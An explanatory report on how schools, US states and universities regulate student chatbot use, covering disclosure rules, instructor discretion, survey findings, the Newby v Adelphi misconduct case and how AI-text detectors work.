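# School and University Policies on Chatbot Use: Ethics, Data Privacy, Academic Integrity and Their Effect on Adoption

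## What chatbot policies in schools and universities are and what they cover

A chatbot policy in a school or university sets out who may use software such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for what work and with what information, and what happens if someone breaks the rules. Hardly any institution had one when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023, UNESCO, the UN education agency, noted that fewer than 10% of educational institutions had formal guidance on the subject (Crompton, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Governing generative AI in higher education*). Such policies are now common, at least in the United States, where most of the research comes from. They differ a good deal in what they cover and whether they are mandatory.

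Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a user's instructions. A chatbot is a generative AI tool that people use through conversation. It can be a general product or one built for teaching. Most of the rules concern student-facing use, in which students interact with the tool, rather than staff use, such as drafting a lesson plan or sorting office mail.

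A policy is binding and the institution can enforce it, while guidance is advisory. Crompton and colleagues add that a governing body, such as a board of trustees, approves a policy, while departments and committees often write guidance to interpret it. In everyday use, the term "policy" is looser. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of a "policy document" in the research and used one that includes institution-wide guidance. The number of institutions counted as having a policy therefore depends on the definition. For example, LaFrance (2026) reports in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Idaho recommends maintaining guidance on AI but recommends against a specific AI policy, so it has a policy only under the looser definition.

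Deployment is an institution's decision to provide a chatbot to staff or students. Adoption here means actual use, whether or not the institution provided or allowed the tool, rather than a district's legal adoption of a policy. Either can happen without the other. A district can pay for a chatbot that few pupils open, and many pupils may use ChatGPT on their phones in a district that has bought nothing. A Common Sense Media survey found in August 2026 that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork. That figure measures adoption, not how many of their schools supplied a tool or had a rule. Policy and use need separate evidence, because a new policy does not necessarily mean more use, and heavy use does not necessarily mean a permissive policy.

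### Who makes the rules

The US federal government has set few binding rules on AI use in classrooms. Older privacy statutes apply, chiefly the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which protects student records, but they don't prescribe an approach to generative AI. The Education Commission of the States (2026), which advises state policymakers, lists an April 2025 presidential order that promotes AI education and a December 2025 order meant to discourage state AI laws that conflict with White House policy.

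Most states advise schools on AI. *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026), a review by the education news outlet Chalkbeat, found that the District of Columbia and at least 37 states had issued recommendations for public schools. At least 13 states had passed laws about AI in education, though these laws most often direct state agencies and districts to write their own guidance. Education Week's tracker, Bushweller's *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (2025, updated 16 November 2026), lists at least 11 states with a "comprehensive policy" on AI in schools.

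These totals differ because they count different things, and both the 13 and the 11 are larger than the number of states that require every district to have a policy. The Education Commission of the States names Tennessee (2024), Arkansas and Ohio (both 2025). FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) adds Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia from the 2026 session, for a total of at least seven. *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026) also found, from a survey of state education agencies, that only 7 of 28 states and territories had issued or planned binding rules for districts. Most of the agencies that responded were already working on AI, so the share across all states at the time was probably lower.

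Section 3301.24 of the Ohio Revised Code (2025) required the state's education department to write a model AI policy by 31 December 2025. Every school district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school then had to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, and could use the model unchanged. The section does not prescribe what a district's policy must contain, and it sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Axios noted in *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) that Ohio does not require schools to deploy AI. As the section is written, a district could comply by banning chatbots altogether. Tennessee's earlier law, unlike Ohio's, requires school boards to report their policies and enforcement methods to the state.

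The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) released its model policy a day before the deadline. The legislature requires a policy, the department offers wording, and the local board chooses the text. *AI in Education* (2025), the model policy, leaves much to districts and teachers. Districts supply their own procedures for suspected misuse, and teachers set the expectations for each assignment, including whether pupils may use a chatbot.

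Illinois law required the State Board of Education to publish guidance by 1 July 2026. The board submitted its *Statewide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about 400 pages long, one day before the deadline. The Education Commission of the States lists no matching requirement for districts to adopt a policy.

Where the state only advises, the local board decides, and it may choose to do nothing. Chalkbeat reports that in July 2026 the board in Manassas City, Virginia, rejected a proposal by one member, Sara Brescia, to add AI misuse to the student code of conduct, with penalties up to expulsion. Another member, Lisa Stevens, had worried that it would burden teachers without giving them a way to identify AI-written work. The code still does not mention AI. New York City delayed its guidance for months amid a backlash before announcing a policy in September 2026.

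State guidance may not have much influence on local policies. *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026) examined the policies of 122 districts and schools. About 63% were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% cited it. The citation rate may understate the states' influence, since a district can borrow a state's wording without credit, but it is little evidence that local boards start from the state's document.

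LaFrance studied the 50 flagship public universities, one per state, and found that all of them leave decisions on student AI use to individual courses. Instructors set the rules in their syllabus or assignment brief, within the university's policy. Forty-four universities provide sample syllabus wording, usually with options ranging from prohibition to free use. Forty-six have central guidance on which tools staff and students should use and with what information. An instructor therefore decides whether a student may use a chatbot, while a technology office has the main say over which one. Other bodies sometimes set rules too, such as the University of Georgia's Graduate School, which restricts AI in theses unless the student has explicit approval.

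Letting instructors set the rules preserves academic freedom, and it seems sensible that a poetry seminar and a programming course should have different ones. But it burdens students, who may face a different rule in each course. Universities routinely tell them to ask before using a chatbot, which LaFrance points out is easier for students who already know how a university works. The pattern is not unique to the United States, as *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) cites a study of 343 universities in five countries that also found widespread instructor discretion.

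### Frameworks outside the United States

International and national frameworks mostly set out principles that others must turn into rules. UNESCO's 2023 guidance, among the first with a global reach, recommended measures to promote equity, transparency and learner safety. The agency has since published competency frameworks for students and educators, but neither these nor the guidance are binding on schools. Australia has a national Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools. *The Global Landscape of Academic Guidelines for Generative AI* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) groups it with texts that call for AI systems to be safe, interpretable and robust. The paper's review of national directives found no country that had banned generative AI specifically in education, though some, such as North Korea, block or lack the technology in general.

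The Russell Group, an association of 24 British research universities, has published common principles on generative AI in education. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites two mappings of UK policy, one of which covers all 24 members. Both found that nearly all institutions require students to acknowledge AI use and that most had opted out of AI detectors, software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Disclosure rules, at least, are more uniform at British universities than at American ones.

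### What the documents contain

Several research teams have collected chatbot policies and counted what they cover. Their percentages are harder to compare than they look, because the teams used different samples and counted different things.

Only 17 of LaFrance's 50 universities (34%) name AI in their academic integrity codes. The other 33 rely on existing bans on unauthorised assistance, meaning help with assessed work that the rules for that work do not permit, and often publish separate AI guidance. LaFrance collected about 400 web pages and documents in January 2025, updated them that August, and coded them by theme. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which coded 91 university policies for 12 themes, concluded that they had developed mainly in response to concerns about integrity and the curriculum. Fourteen of the policies contained a total prohibition. Only three mentioned checking a chatbot's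 output for errors, although universities often remind students that they are responsible for the accuracy of their work.

In schools, district policies focus more on academic integrity than state documents do. Chalkbeat found that state documents often give integrity a page or a few paragraphs and spend more space on AI literacy and ways for teachers to save time. Britten describes most district policies as rules of student conduct, so districts deal with cheating largely without the state's help.

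University documents often address privacy, though usually under another name. Data and tool guidance appears at 92% of flagships, mostly as a list of approved tools, meaning products that the institution has reviewed and permits. Thirty-nine recommend such a list and seven require approved tools in certain settings. There is less evidence for school districts. Britten's scale includes attention to privacy and ethics in the definition of its second level, "Guided Integration", which covers 27.9% of the sample. That figure is best read as a minimum, since policies at other levels may address privacy too.

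Ethics is the vaguest category. Nora McDonald and three colleagues gathered 141 documents from 116 American universities with the highest level of research activity. Four researchers developed a list of codes from 20 of the documents and applied it to the rest. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Most top US research universities now encourage generative AI use* that 63% of the universities encouraged use and 52% discussed its ethics, but "ethics" covered a broad range of topics. LaFrance looked more narrowly for explicit mention of equity and access and found it at 19 of 50 universities (38%).

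Jiao and colleagues read 80 guidelines from six continents for themes, then sorted them by computer according to distinctive vocabulary. Fairness, privacy and unequal access recur throughout. The team replaced any university that had no guidelines with one that did, so the study cannot show how common guidelines are. The 80 "university-level" entries also include several government documents, among them a Peruvian national AI strategy.

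What ought to be in a policy is a separate question, and Crompton and colleagues put it to 35 specialists from 22 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and respond again until a common position emerges. The panel settled on eight areas:

- academic integrity
- ethical and responsible use
- privacy and protection
- equitable access
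- generative AI literacy
- integration strategy
- human oversight and accountability
- institutional support and infrastructure

This is expert opinion, so it doesn't show what universities have written, but it is a useful standard for judging their policies. By that standard, the policies of American flagship universities are strong on data but weak on access.

Researchers have also ranked policies from strict to permissive, with mixed success. LaFrance classed 64% of the flagships as balanced, 20% as favoring innovation and 16% as restrictive. Britten's five levels for schools are active encouragement (3.3%), guided integration (27.9%), teacher-directed use (44.3%), restriction (17.2%) and outright prohibition (7.4%). The teacher-directed and restrictive levels are both defined to include policies that allow AI only with a teacher's permission, so the two must differ mainly in how much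 they emphasize penalties. A university may also promote AI literacy while forbidding AI in a particular exam, which is why *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* questions whether a single scale from ban to permission can capture such policies.

65% of Britten's school documents address mainly students, 22% address students and staff together, and one organisation's policy concentrates on staff. Britten thinks the emphasis should be reversed, because the districts she worked with had run greater risks from adults, such as employees who put special-education evaluations into a chatbot without removing the child's details. Universities write for instructors as well as students, and McDonald's team warned that this advice can burden instructors, since much of it implies that they should substantially revise their courses. *Wording Matters* (2026), an analysis of policies from 101 American universities,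 found that students get more detail on what is forbidden than on how to show that they complied.

### One essay under the Ohio model

Suppose an Ohio district has adopted the model policy word for word, and a pupil there pastes a history essay into a chatbot and asks it to improve the essay.

The model policy allows AI to support student work, for instance with brainstorming or feedback, but not to replace it. Within that rule, the teacher's instructions for each assignment determine what is permitted. A pupil who asks a chatbot to "improve" a piece of writing can get a list of weak paragraphs, which counts as feedback, or a rewritten conclusion, which counts as replacement. The pupil may not know which it will be until the chatbot replies.

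A pupil whose teacher allows chatbot feedback can still break the model policy by using a consumer account (a personal account opened under the vendor's public terms), because the policy forbids tools that the district has not approved. If the pupil's essay discusses a grandparent's illness or immigration papers, that information goes to a company with which the district may have no contract.

The ethics clause still applies when the tool is approved and the teacher allows its use. It describes AI as a support for learning and "not a substitute for student effort", and it expects users to examine the output critically and be open about having used it. A pupil who accepts every suggestion unread falls short of this clause even if they meet the conditions on permission and data, though this seems hard to detect.

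The model policy does not make clear which tools need approval. Its definition of generative AI excludes the grammar and spelling suggestions common in word processors, but its approval rule covers "AI tools", which it defines more broadly. A district that reads the policy literally would have to decide whether the spellchecker needs approval.

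## Which uses are allowed and what students must disclose

Most rules on chatbots permit specific tasks rather than the tool as a whole. A student may be allowed to have ChatGPT explain a theorem but not write the proof. The distinction depends on whether the chatbot would be doing the work that the course is supposed to teach or the assignment is supposed to test.

*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes how one computing lecturer varies the rules on AI by course. The lecturer bars AI in introductory programming because students who hand over their first loops and pointers never learn to write them. In data structures, students may use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on projects but not in class exercises or in exams, which they write on paper. In the AI course, students must use AI, but their reflective writing must be in their own voice.

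A few rules single out a type of tool. Robert Morris University's August 2026 policy, *Academic Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, generally forbids students from completing coursework with "agentic" AI, software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Even this is close to a rule about tasks, since such software can do a whole assignment.

### When the instructor says nothing

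Instructors usually decide what AI use their own course allows, but some never set a policy, so an institution needs a default. Robert Morris prohibits AI in a course if the syllabus has no AI policy. Brandeis University in Massachusetts has the same default, according to *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026), a report in the student newspaper, The Justice. Under a default ban, instructors decide whether to allow AI and for which work.

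*Silent on Code?* (2026) compared 13 Canadian polytechnics with 14 research universities. Eight of the polytechnics state that students may not use chatbots unless the instructor permits it, but only four of the universities do (Toronto, McMaster, British Columbia and Manitoba). McGill tells its members not to assume any default, so in practice students have to ask.

Where AI is permitted by default, students may use it within general limits and instructors decide which work must be done without it. *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* describes a similar policy at the University of Southampton, which is to "cautiously encourage" AI as a support for study. Students there must never present work that AI has partly created as purely their own. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* found that permission within limits was the most common default, in 24 of 55 documents.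 Another 14 left the decision to staff, and only four prohibited AI. Nearly half the documents are British and about ten are publishers' or editors' rules for authors, so the count is weak evidence about universities elsewhere.

A default ban protects instructors who forget to write a rule, but students who don't know about the ban can break it by accident. The Justice surveyed 31 Brandeis students and described a course in which the professor had given no written permission to use AI. Only 42% knew that they could not use it. The other 58% believed that they could use it to some degree, or unless the professor forbade it. A student newspaper's survey of 31 people is weak evidence about a whole university, but the mistake is easy to make and could lead to a misconduct charge.

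Robert Morris also makes its default less certain. It tells students that chatbot use is banned if their instructor gives no guidance, but tells instructors that a lack of guidance "does not automatically result in a violation", though it may if the student had no authorization. A student accused of a violation may not know which statement applies.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*, every syllabus has had to include a clear statement on AI since July 2026, and instructors choose whether to allow it in their courses.

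### Labels and scales

Default rules apply in courses where instructors set no rules of their own. For instructors who do, many institutions provide a standard set of labels for chatbot use, so that students see the same few terms in every course. Of the 55 documents covered in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, 31 define named categories of use.

The simplest way to set out which uses are allowed is a traffic light system. Red means no AI, green means students may use it freely, and amber means some uses are allowed but not others. New York City's school system drafted such a scheme and then abandoned it. Red and green need little explanation, but nearly all the difficult cases are amber, and for those the instructor still has to write out what is acceptable.

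Graded scales divide partial permission into more specific levels. The best known is the AI Assessment Scale, which in its 2024 revision has five levels: no AI, AI for planning, AI as a collaborator, full use of AI, and exploration of new uses. The instructor picks a level for each assessment. At the planning level, students may use a chatbot for ideas but must then write without it. The scale doesn't specify which level suits which assignment, and it doesn't cover every borderline use within a level.

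St. John Fisher University, a small private university in Rochester, New York, labels AI use "prohibited", "permitted" or "required". When it is required, students who object to AI on principle, or who don't want to give a company their data, can no longer abstain. Some instructors instead promise never to ask students to use generative AI, and *Example Syllabus Language on AI Use* (2026), from the American Association of University Professors, offers sample wording for this promise.

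At first, St. John Fisher instructors chose one label for the whole course. Many found this too broad, and since the 2024–25 academic year instructors have labelled individual assignments instead. The university also lets all students use AI for some purposes in every course, including personal study and brainstorming. A "prohibited" label now covers particular assessed work, and an instructor cannot use it to stop students from studying with a chatbot at home.

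### What instructors have chosen

Chirikov (2026), in *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, examined how instructors have used this freedom by studying 31,692 publicly available syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at a large public university in Texas. A large language model, the kind of software that runs chatbots, classified the syllabi, which would have taken people about 3,000 hours. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reports that instructors adopted highly restrictive policies after ChatGPT appeared but have since relaxed them in every discipline except the arts and humanities.

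The reasons instructors gave also changed. Academic integrity was the main theme in 63% of course materials in spring 2023 and 49% in autumn 2025, while requirements to attribute AI use rose from 1% to 29%. Instructors have mostly moved from forbidding AI to setting conditions on it. Few present it as a benefit, and references to AI as a tool for learning reached only 11%.

The study's figures for particular tasks differ widely:

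| Task | Policies mentioning the task that ban AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

These are shares of the policies that mention each task, not of all courses, so they don't show that four in five courses allow AI for coding. A history lecturer has no reason to mention code, and an instructor who bans AI in one sentence may name no tasks at all. *Editrail* (2026) asked programming instructors about their rules. In introductory courses, eight banned AI entirely, twelve allowed it with conditions, and none allowed it without restriction. Applied and specialized courses were more open.

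The table's distinction between revising and editing is the most awkward one for students, because a single request to improve an essay, like the Ohio pupil's, can lead to either.

The Daily Californian's *‘On our own’* (2026) fits the pattern by discipline, with a smaller sample of classes from the University of California, Berkeley. Every humanities class in the sample banned AI, while almost 60% of all the classes allowed some use. The only two that encouraged it were upper-division engineering courses. This makes sense if the rules depend on the task, because drafting is a large part of what students practise in a literature seminar.

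In *From Caution to Adoption*, Sabourin (2026) tracked AI rules in more than 3,300 syllabi over five semesters at St. John Fisher, where Sabourin is a digital learning administrator. Coders only checked which of the university's standard statements each syllabus contained, so they had little to interpret. The share of courses that banned AI outright fell from 57% to 23%.

| | Fall 2023 | Spring 2024 | Fall 2024 | Spring 2025 | Fall 2025 |
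|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only | 57% | 52% | 32% | 34% | 23% |
| Ban on at least some work | 57% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| Permitted for at least some work | 40% | 45% | 63% | 62% | 71% |
| Required for at least some work | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

Part of the fall comes from a change in the form, which let instructors choose only one label until spring 2024. In the first semester with several labels, the share of courses with only a ban dropped from 52% to 32%. An instructor who kept the ban on every essay but allowed AI in one exercise would have left the ban-only group without becoming much more permissive. The drop from 34% to 23% a year later is better evidence that instructors had changed their minds, because the form offered the same options in both years.

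The starting figure is also a little high, because the 550 syllabi counted in fall 2023 were all labelled prohibited, permitted or required, and another 107 with no AI statement were left out. With those included, 48% of courses banned AI outright. The decline is still large, but the share of courses that banned AI for at least some work did not fall over the same period. Instructors at St. John Fisher have largely replaced course-wide bans on AI with bans on its use in particular assignments.

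### What a disclosure contains

Students who are allowed to use a chatbot often must disclose whether and how they used it in their work. Robert Morris sets a fairly demanding minimum, which requires students to name the tool and its version, explain what they used it for, supply the prompts or a link to the conversation, and show how they changed the output or worked it into the assignment. A link must include the complete, unaltered exchange, and screenshots count only if the instructor accepts them.

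Other rules require much less disclosure. A sample statement in Texas Woman's University's *Syllabus Statements* suggests a footnote saying that the student "used ChatGPT to generate three possible questions". The University of Melbourne wants a written acknowledgment of the use and its extent, while Princeton and Georgetown want detailed explanations, according to QS Insights Magazine. Some institutions put the declaration on a coversheet or a separate form that students submit with the work.

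Disclosure serves a different purpose from citation, although the two are similar and universities often conflate them. A citation credits an author and lets the reader look up the source. A chatbot is not an author in that sense, and a reader who enters the same prompt may get a different answer. In a disclosure, the student tells the marker how they produced the work, including help that left no words to quote, such as a chatbot's objections to an early draft. A student could correctly cite one sentence from ChatGPT and still fail to disclose that ChatGPT planned the whole essay.

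Treating copying from a chatbot as plagiarism can mislead students. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 American undergraduates who used AI for writing assignments. Some reasoned that plagiarism is wrong because it takes something from another person, and that nobody loses anything when a student copies from a chatbot. This is a fair point about credit, but a marker still needs to know what the student can do.

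Disclosure does not make a forbidden use acceptable. If a course bans AI drafting, a student who declares that ChatGPT wrote the essay has still broken the rule. A student who has permission to use AI can also commit an offence by failing to disclose it. Robert Morris, for example, treats use without proper referencing as plagiarism by default.

The mechanics of disclosure alone discourage some students. In The Justice's survey, 42% felt only slightly confident about how to acknowledge AI use, and 16% felt not at all confident. Only half had received guidance in class.

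### How many students disclose

The most cited figure comes from Chahna Gonsalves's study at King's Business School in London, where the coursework coversheet included a compulsory declaration of AI use. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that 74% of students did not complete it. Loughborough University describes the same result as 74% failing to declare AI use, but students who used no AI might also have left the declaration blank, so it's less clear how many were hiding AI use.

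In interviews, King's students attributed the failure to declare AI use to fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and their peers' behaviour. They felt that filling in the declaration was like admitting to plagiarism. Loughborough adds that some students misunderstand or forget the requirement, while others deliberately conceal use they know is improper.

Students who disclose AI use may leave out most of it. One student interviewed by Kim and colleagues took a course that allowed AI if students attached their prompts. The student attached only the first few, thinking the instructor would react badly to 25 screenshots. A student interviewed for *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) would declare help with grammar or organizing ideas but hesitate if AI had contributed more to the writing. This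 reluctance may explain why declarations look so alike. In *Themes in the declared use of generative artificial intelligence*, Maguire, English and Cao (2025) studied a cyber-security assessment in which students could use AI if they declared and explained it. According to *Structuring Transparency*, they found that many students reported surface-level uses such as proofreading, and few explained how AI had shaped their reasoning or design decisions.

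*Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) found that 46% of surveyed students supported compulsory declaration of AI use, 19% opposed it and 35% were neutral. The paper argues that students whose use is limited or permitted are the most likely to declare it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely. Declarations would then come mainly from students who were following the rules, which is a serious weakness if the policy is meant to reveal misuse.

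Some courses have done much better than King's. At the University of Cape Town, one course had students submit a declaration form with the assignment, and *Demonstrating responsible AI use* reports that all of them completed it. Only a handful seemed dishonest. Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* reports that students responded well to another scheme, used in two editions of a course with 214 students in total. Both accounts come from the people running the courses, who could not count dishonest declarations they failed to detect. Still, the accounts show that high completion is possible when the declaration is part of the assignment and the instructor evidently reads it.

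The instructor's attitude seems to matter as much as the form. Students in *Wording Matters* described stigma as a reason not to disclose their AI use. One recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct attribution. In courses like that, students treated acknowledgment as routine.

The evidence here on whether disclosing AI use lowers marks is mostly about students' fears. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), a study of students of academic English, found that those who worried more about making a bad impression were less willing to disclose. Some expected lower grades or damage to their reputation. In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways*, a student predicted that a teacher would check the work more carefully after a declaration. Neither result shows how markers behave. A researcher could test this by giving markers the same essay with and without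 a declaration and comparing the grades and the markers' trust in the student.

For now, students have some reason to fear declaring AI use, since a declaration can become evidence in a misconduct case. Robert Morris University offers some protection, as its instructors may not lower a student's grade over AI unless the university has found a violation of its integrity policy. This rules out an open penalty, but it would be hard to detect a marker who grades an essay lower because the declaration made them think less of it.

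### A second-language writer has the grammar corrected

Most instructors with a rule on editing would probably let a student use a chatbot to correct the grammar in an essay written in English as a second language. Only 17% of the Texas policies that mention editing or proofreading ban AI for it, and *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) found that university guidelines often treat grammar, spelling and reference checks as the safest use of AI.

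Correcting a second-language writer's grammar can mean rewriting the sentence. In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, Çelik (2026), who teaches English at Balikesir University in Turkey, criticizes the common rule that students may use AI for brainstorming but not for generating text. Çelik argues that the rule assumes writers have little trouble producing the language. It is in effect stricter for second-language writers, who may have an idea but struggle to put it into words, than for native speakers, who give up little by following it.

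Multilingual students are often graded on the English they are still learning, so handing the writing to a chatbot can hurt their progress and their grade. For this reason, Çelik does not conclude that they should generate their essays. Çelik recommends that instructors state whether an assignment assesses language, content or both, and how students may use AI for each, then test the rule on an imagined multilingual student before publishing it.

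This is an opinion article, but the remedy seems right, and what it allows depends on the course. If the history essay assesses only historical argument, a chatbot can correct the English without doing the assessed work, whereas in an English composition course it would be doing that work. Both a general exemption for second-language writers and a general ban would therefore be mistakes.

Robert Morris University allows students whose first language is not English to use AI translation in lectures and discussions, but not in assessed work unless the instructor explicitly permits it. The restriction applies to AI grammar checkers but not to standard spell-checkers that generate no text. If the syllabus doesn't address AI use, a student may correct spelling with a spell-checker but not verb endings with a chatbot, even in a course where neither affects the grade. In such a course, a sensible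 instructor would give written permission for chatbot grammar corrections and say whether students must disclose them.

### A student asks for an outline and writes every sentence

Here the chatbot supplies the order of the argument, but the student writes every word of the essay. The student would break a rule against AI assistance, but not one against submitting AI-generated text.

The labels are clearer about the outline. It is acceptable at the planning level of the AI Assessment Scale. The Texas Woman's University statement names draft outlines but allows them only if the assignment instructions say so and the student cites the help. Brandeis would forbid the outline in a course with no AI statement, although students in The Justice's survey thought brainstorming was acceptable in such a course. St. John Fisher lets all students brainstorm with AI, but they would have to decide whether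 an outline counts as brainstorming.

Whether a chatbot's outline should be acceptable depends on what the marker wants to assess. A borrowed structure may not matter much in a timed-writing class, but in a philosophy course, choosing which objections to answer and in what order can be the hardest part of the essay. A student who follows a chatbot's plan has skipped that part, however well they write the sentences. But several of the students Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that their own ideas, directions or later paraphrasing made the result theirs.

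Students can also take permission to use AI at one stage of an assignment as permission to use it at the next. One interviewee's syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas, and the student took this to mean that pasting AI-generated text was fine, which the instructor presumably didn't intend. A rule such as "You may use a chatbot to plan, but close it before you start writing" would have been harder to misread.

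An honest disclosure in this case would include the outline and what the student changed in it. "I used ChatGPT for ideas" would be true, but the marker couldn't tell from it whether the student or ChatGPT built the argument.

### The word processor has AI switched on

In this case the student accepts, without much thought, some of the word processor's suggestions for finishing sentences and rephrasing paragraphs, but never opens a chatbot.

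Robert Morris University bans AI use by default, and its policy covers AI features inside word processors and learning platforms. A student could therefore break the rules by accepting a word processor's AI-generated text suggestion. The researcher Chirikov told Kapoor, in an interview for the University of California, that even a Google search now uses AI. A literal ban on AI in coursework would therefore also forbid Google searches.

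Disclosure rules fit this case badly too. They call for students to report their prompts, but a sentence completion has no prompt. They also depend on students knowing what help they received. Kim and colleagues compared essays with chat logs and found that two students who objected to copying and pasting AI text had done so without realizing it. Those students had deliberately opened a chatbot, so students whose software completes their sentences may be even less aware of the help they receive.

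A rule about the task works better because students can follow it without knowing which features count as AI. For example, an instructor can allow software to mark errors but not to write new words, and tell students to switch off text suggestions for the assignment. The instructor still can't easily tell whether a finished sentence came from a suggestion, so it makes little sense to punish a student as severely for accepting one suggested phrase as for submitting a ghostwritten essay.

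### Instructor discretion or one rule

All three cases support letting instructors decide, because the right rule depends on what the assignment is for. The computing lecturer who bars AI from the first programming course and requires it in the AI course could not do both under a single rule. *Trained to stop learning* (2026), from the British higher education publication Wonkhe, lists among its findings that "uniform policy will misfire in almost every context", because disciplines differ in their structure. Discretion also lets instructors adjust a rule when the software changes, without waiting for a committee.

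But instructors who can set their own rules don't always know what to allow. *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) describes a campus that decided against a central policy statement. Many physics instructors there were unsure which uses to accept, and some gave their students no guidelines. The National Communication Association's *What Are We Telling Our Students About AI?* notes that institutions generally let instructors set their own AI rules but give them too little support to make informed choices.

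In The Justice's survey, 77% of students said AI policies differed across their courses, and some found the exceptions hard to remember. Kim and colleagues found students who had confused one course's policy with another's. A single rule would be easier to learn, and would make it harder for an accused student to claim they had misunderstood it.

The case for uniformity is stronger for the form of the rules than for their content. A university can require a statement in every syllabus, define a few labels that mean the same thing in every course, and use one disclosure form, while instructors choose the label for each assignment. St. John Fisher does roughly this, but without a common disclosure form. This approach addresses much of the complaint about confusion while still letting courses differ.

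Some of the students surveyed at Brandeis wanted expectations set by department instead. McMaster University in Ontario similarly refers instructors to norms that programs agree with their department chairs. Departmental expectations would settle many unjustified differences between neighbouring courses, but departments would still need to use judgment, since the computing lecturer's ban and requirement both apply within the same degree.

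## How misuse is proved and how assessment is redesigned

A student commits misconduct by using a chatbot on assessed work in a way the rules for that work do not permit, or by hiding a use that the rules require them to disclose. Universities usually treat this as unauthorised assistance.

Ordinary plagiarism is much easier to prove than chatbot misuse. Matching software finds the passage the student copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. A chatbot writes new text for each request, so there is usually no source to match. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism checkers, cannot provide evidence for their results, so nobody can check those results against anything.

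Contract cheating, in which a student gets another person to do the work, often leaves no source text either, but that person may have kept messages or a record of payment. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the chat log, which is in the student's account. Unless the student hands it over or admits the use, the university has to infer what happened from the text and from what the student can show about how they wrote it.

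### One case from suspicion to finding

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a world civilization course. Newby is autistic and had help with the essay from a tutor in the university's support program. The professor gave it a zero. The essay scored 100% on an AI detector made by Turnitin, whose software many universities already use to find copied text.

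According to Marber (2026), the judge who later heard *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Newby then met the professor and denied that AI had written the essay. The professor reported the case to the academic integrity officer the same day, adding that Newby had mentioned using Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features. Newby sent the officer written objections, with results from two other detectors that gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

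Two weeks later the officer notified Newby of a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor, who had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, then emailed Newby in some surprise. The professor wrote that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal within two days.

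In January 2026 the court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser guaranteed under its code of conduct, and the officer had ignored the two other detector results. The judge did not consider Newby's appeal a real one because it went to the person who had made the original decision.

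Newby won because of how Adelphi reached its decision. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline and ask mainly whether they acted arbitrarily or broke their own rules. The ruling therefore does not settle who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, describes a fairer procedure in its *Casework note*. The university should tell the student in writing which rule it thinks they may have broken and why. It should share all relevant evidence, including any detector report, in time for the student to respond, and direct them to support such as a students' union adviser.

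The university has to prove the accusation on the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. Adelphi's code sets essentially the same standard, under the American name "preponderance". This is far below the criminal standard, though a student found guilty of misconduct can lose a degree.

The OIA, the student ombudsman, expects universities to consider several kinds of evidence. They may ask for notes and drafts, look at the data stored with a file, compare the essay with the student's earlier work, or hold a viva (an oral examination) on its content. The student should have a chance to comment on each. If the university finds misconduct, it should give its reasons and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. For minor or first offences, the OIA considers it good practice to teach the student the rules.

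One of the ombudsman's cases, described in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, shows why it matters that students see the evidence. An autistic student accused of using AI explained how they had planned the essay and supplied notes. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, but did not share all of that material with the student, and gave the essay a zero. The ombudsman upheld the student's complaint. The university then reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct.

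### How detectors score a text

Three detectors gave Newby's essay scores at opposite ends of the scale. This can happen because detectors do not all measure the same thing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides detectors into three families.

Token-statistics detectors use a language model to estimate how predictable each word is from the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so the detectors give a high AI score to text with low "perplexity", the researchers' term for unpredictability.

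Zero-shot detectors also use these probabilities but compare them in more elaborate ways, for example by checking the same text against two language models. They need no training on examples of AI writing.

Developers train classifiers on large collections of text labelled as human- or machine-written, and the software learns patterns that separate the two. Even the developers may not know which patterns a classifier relies on.

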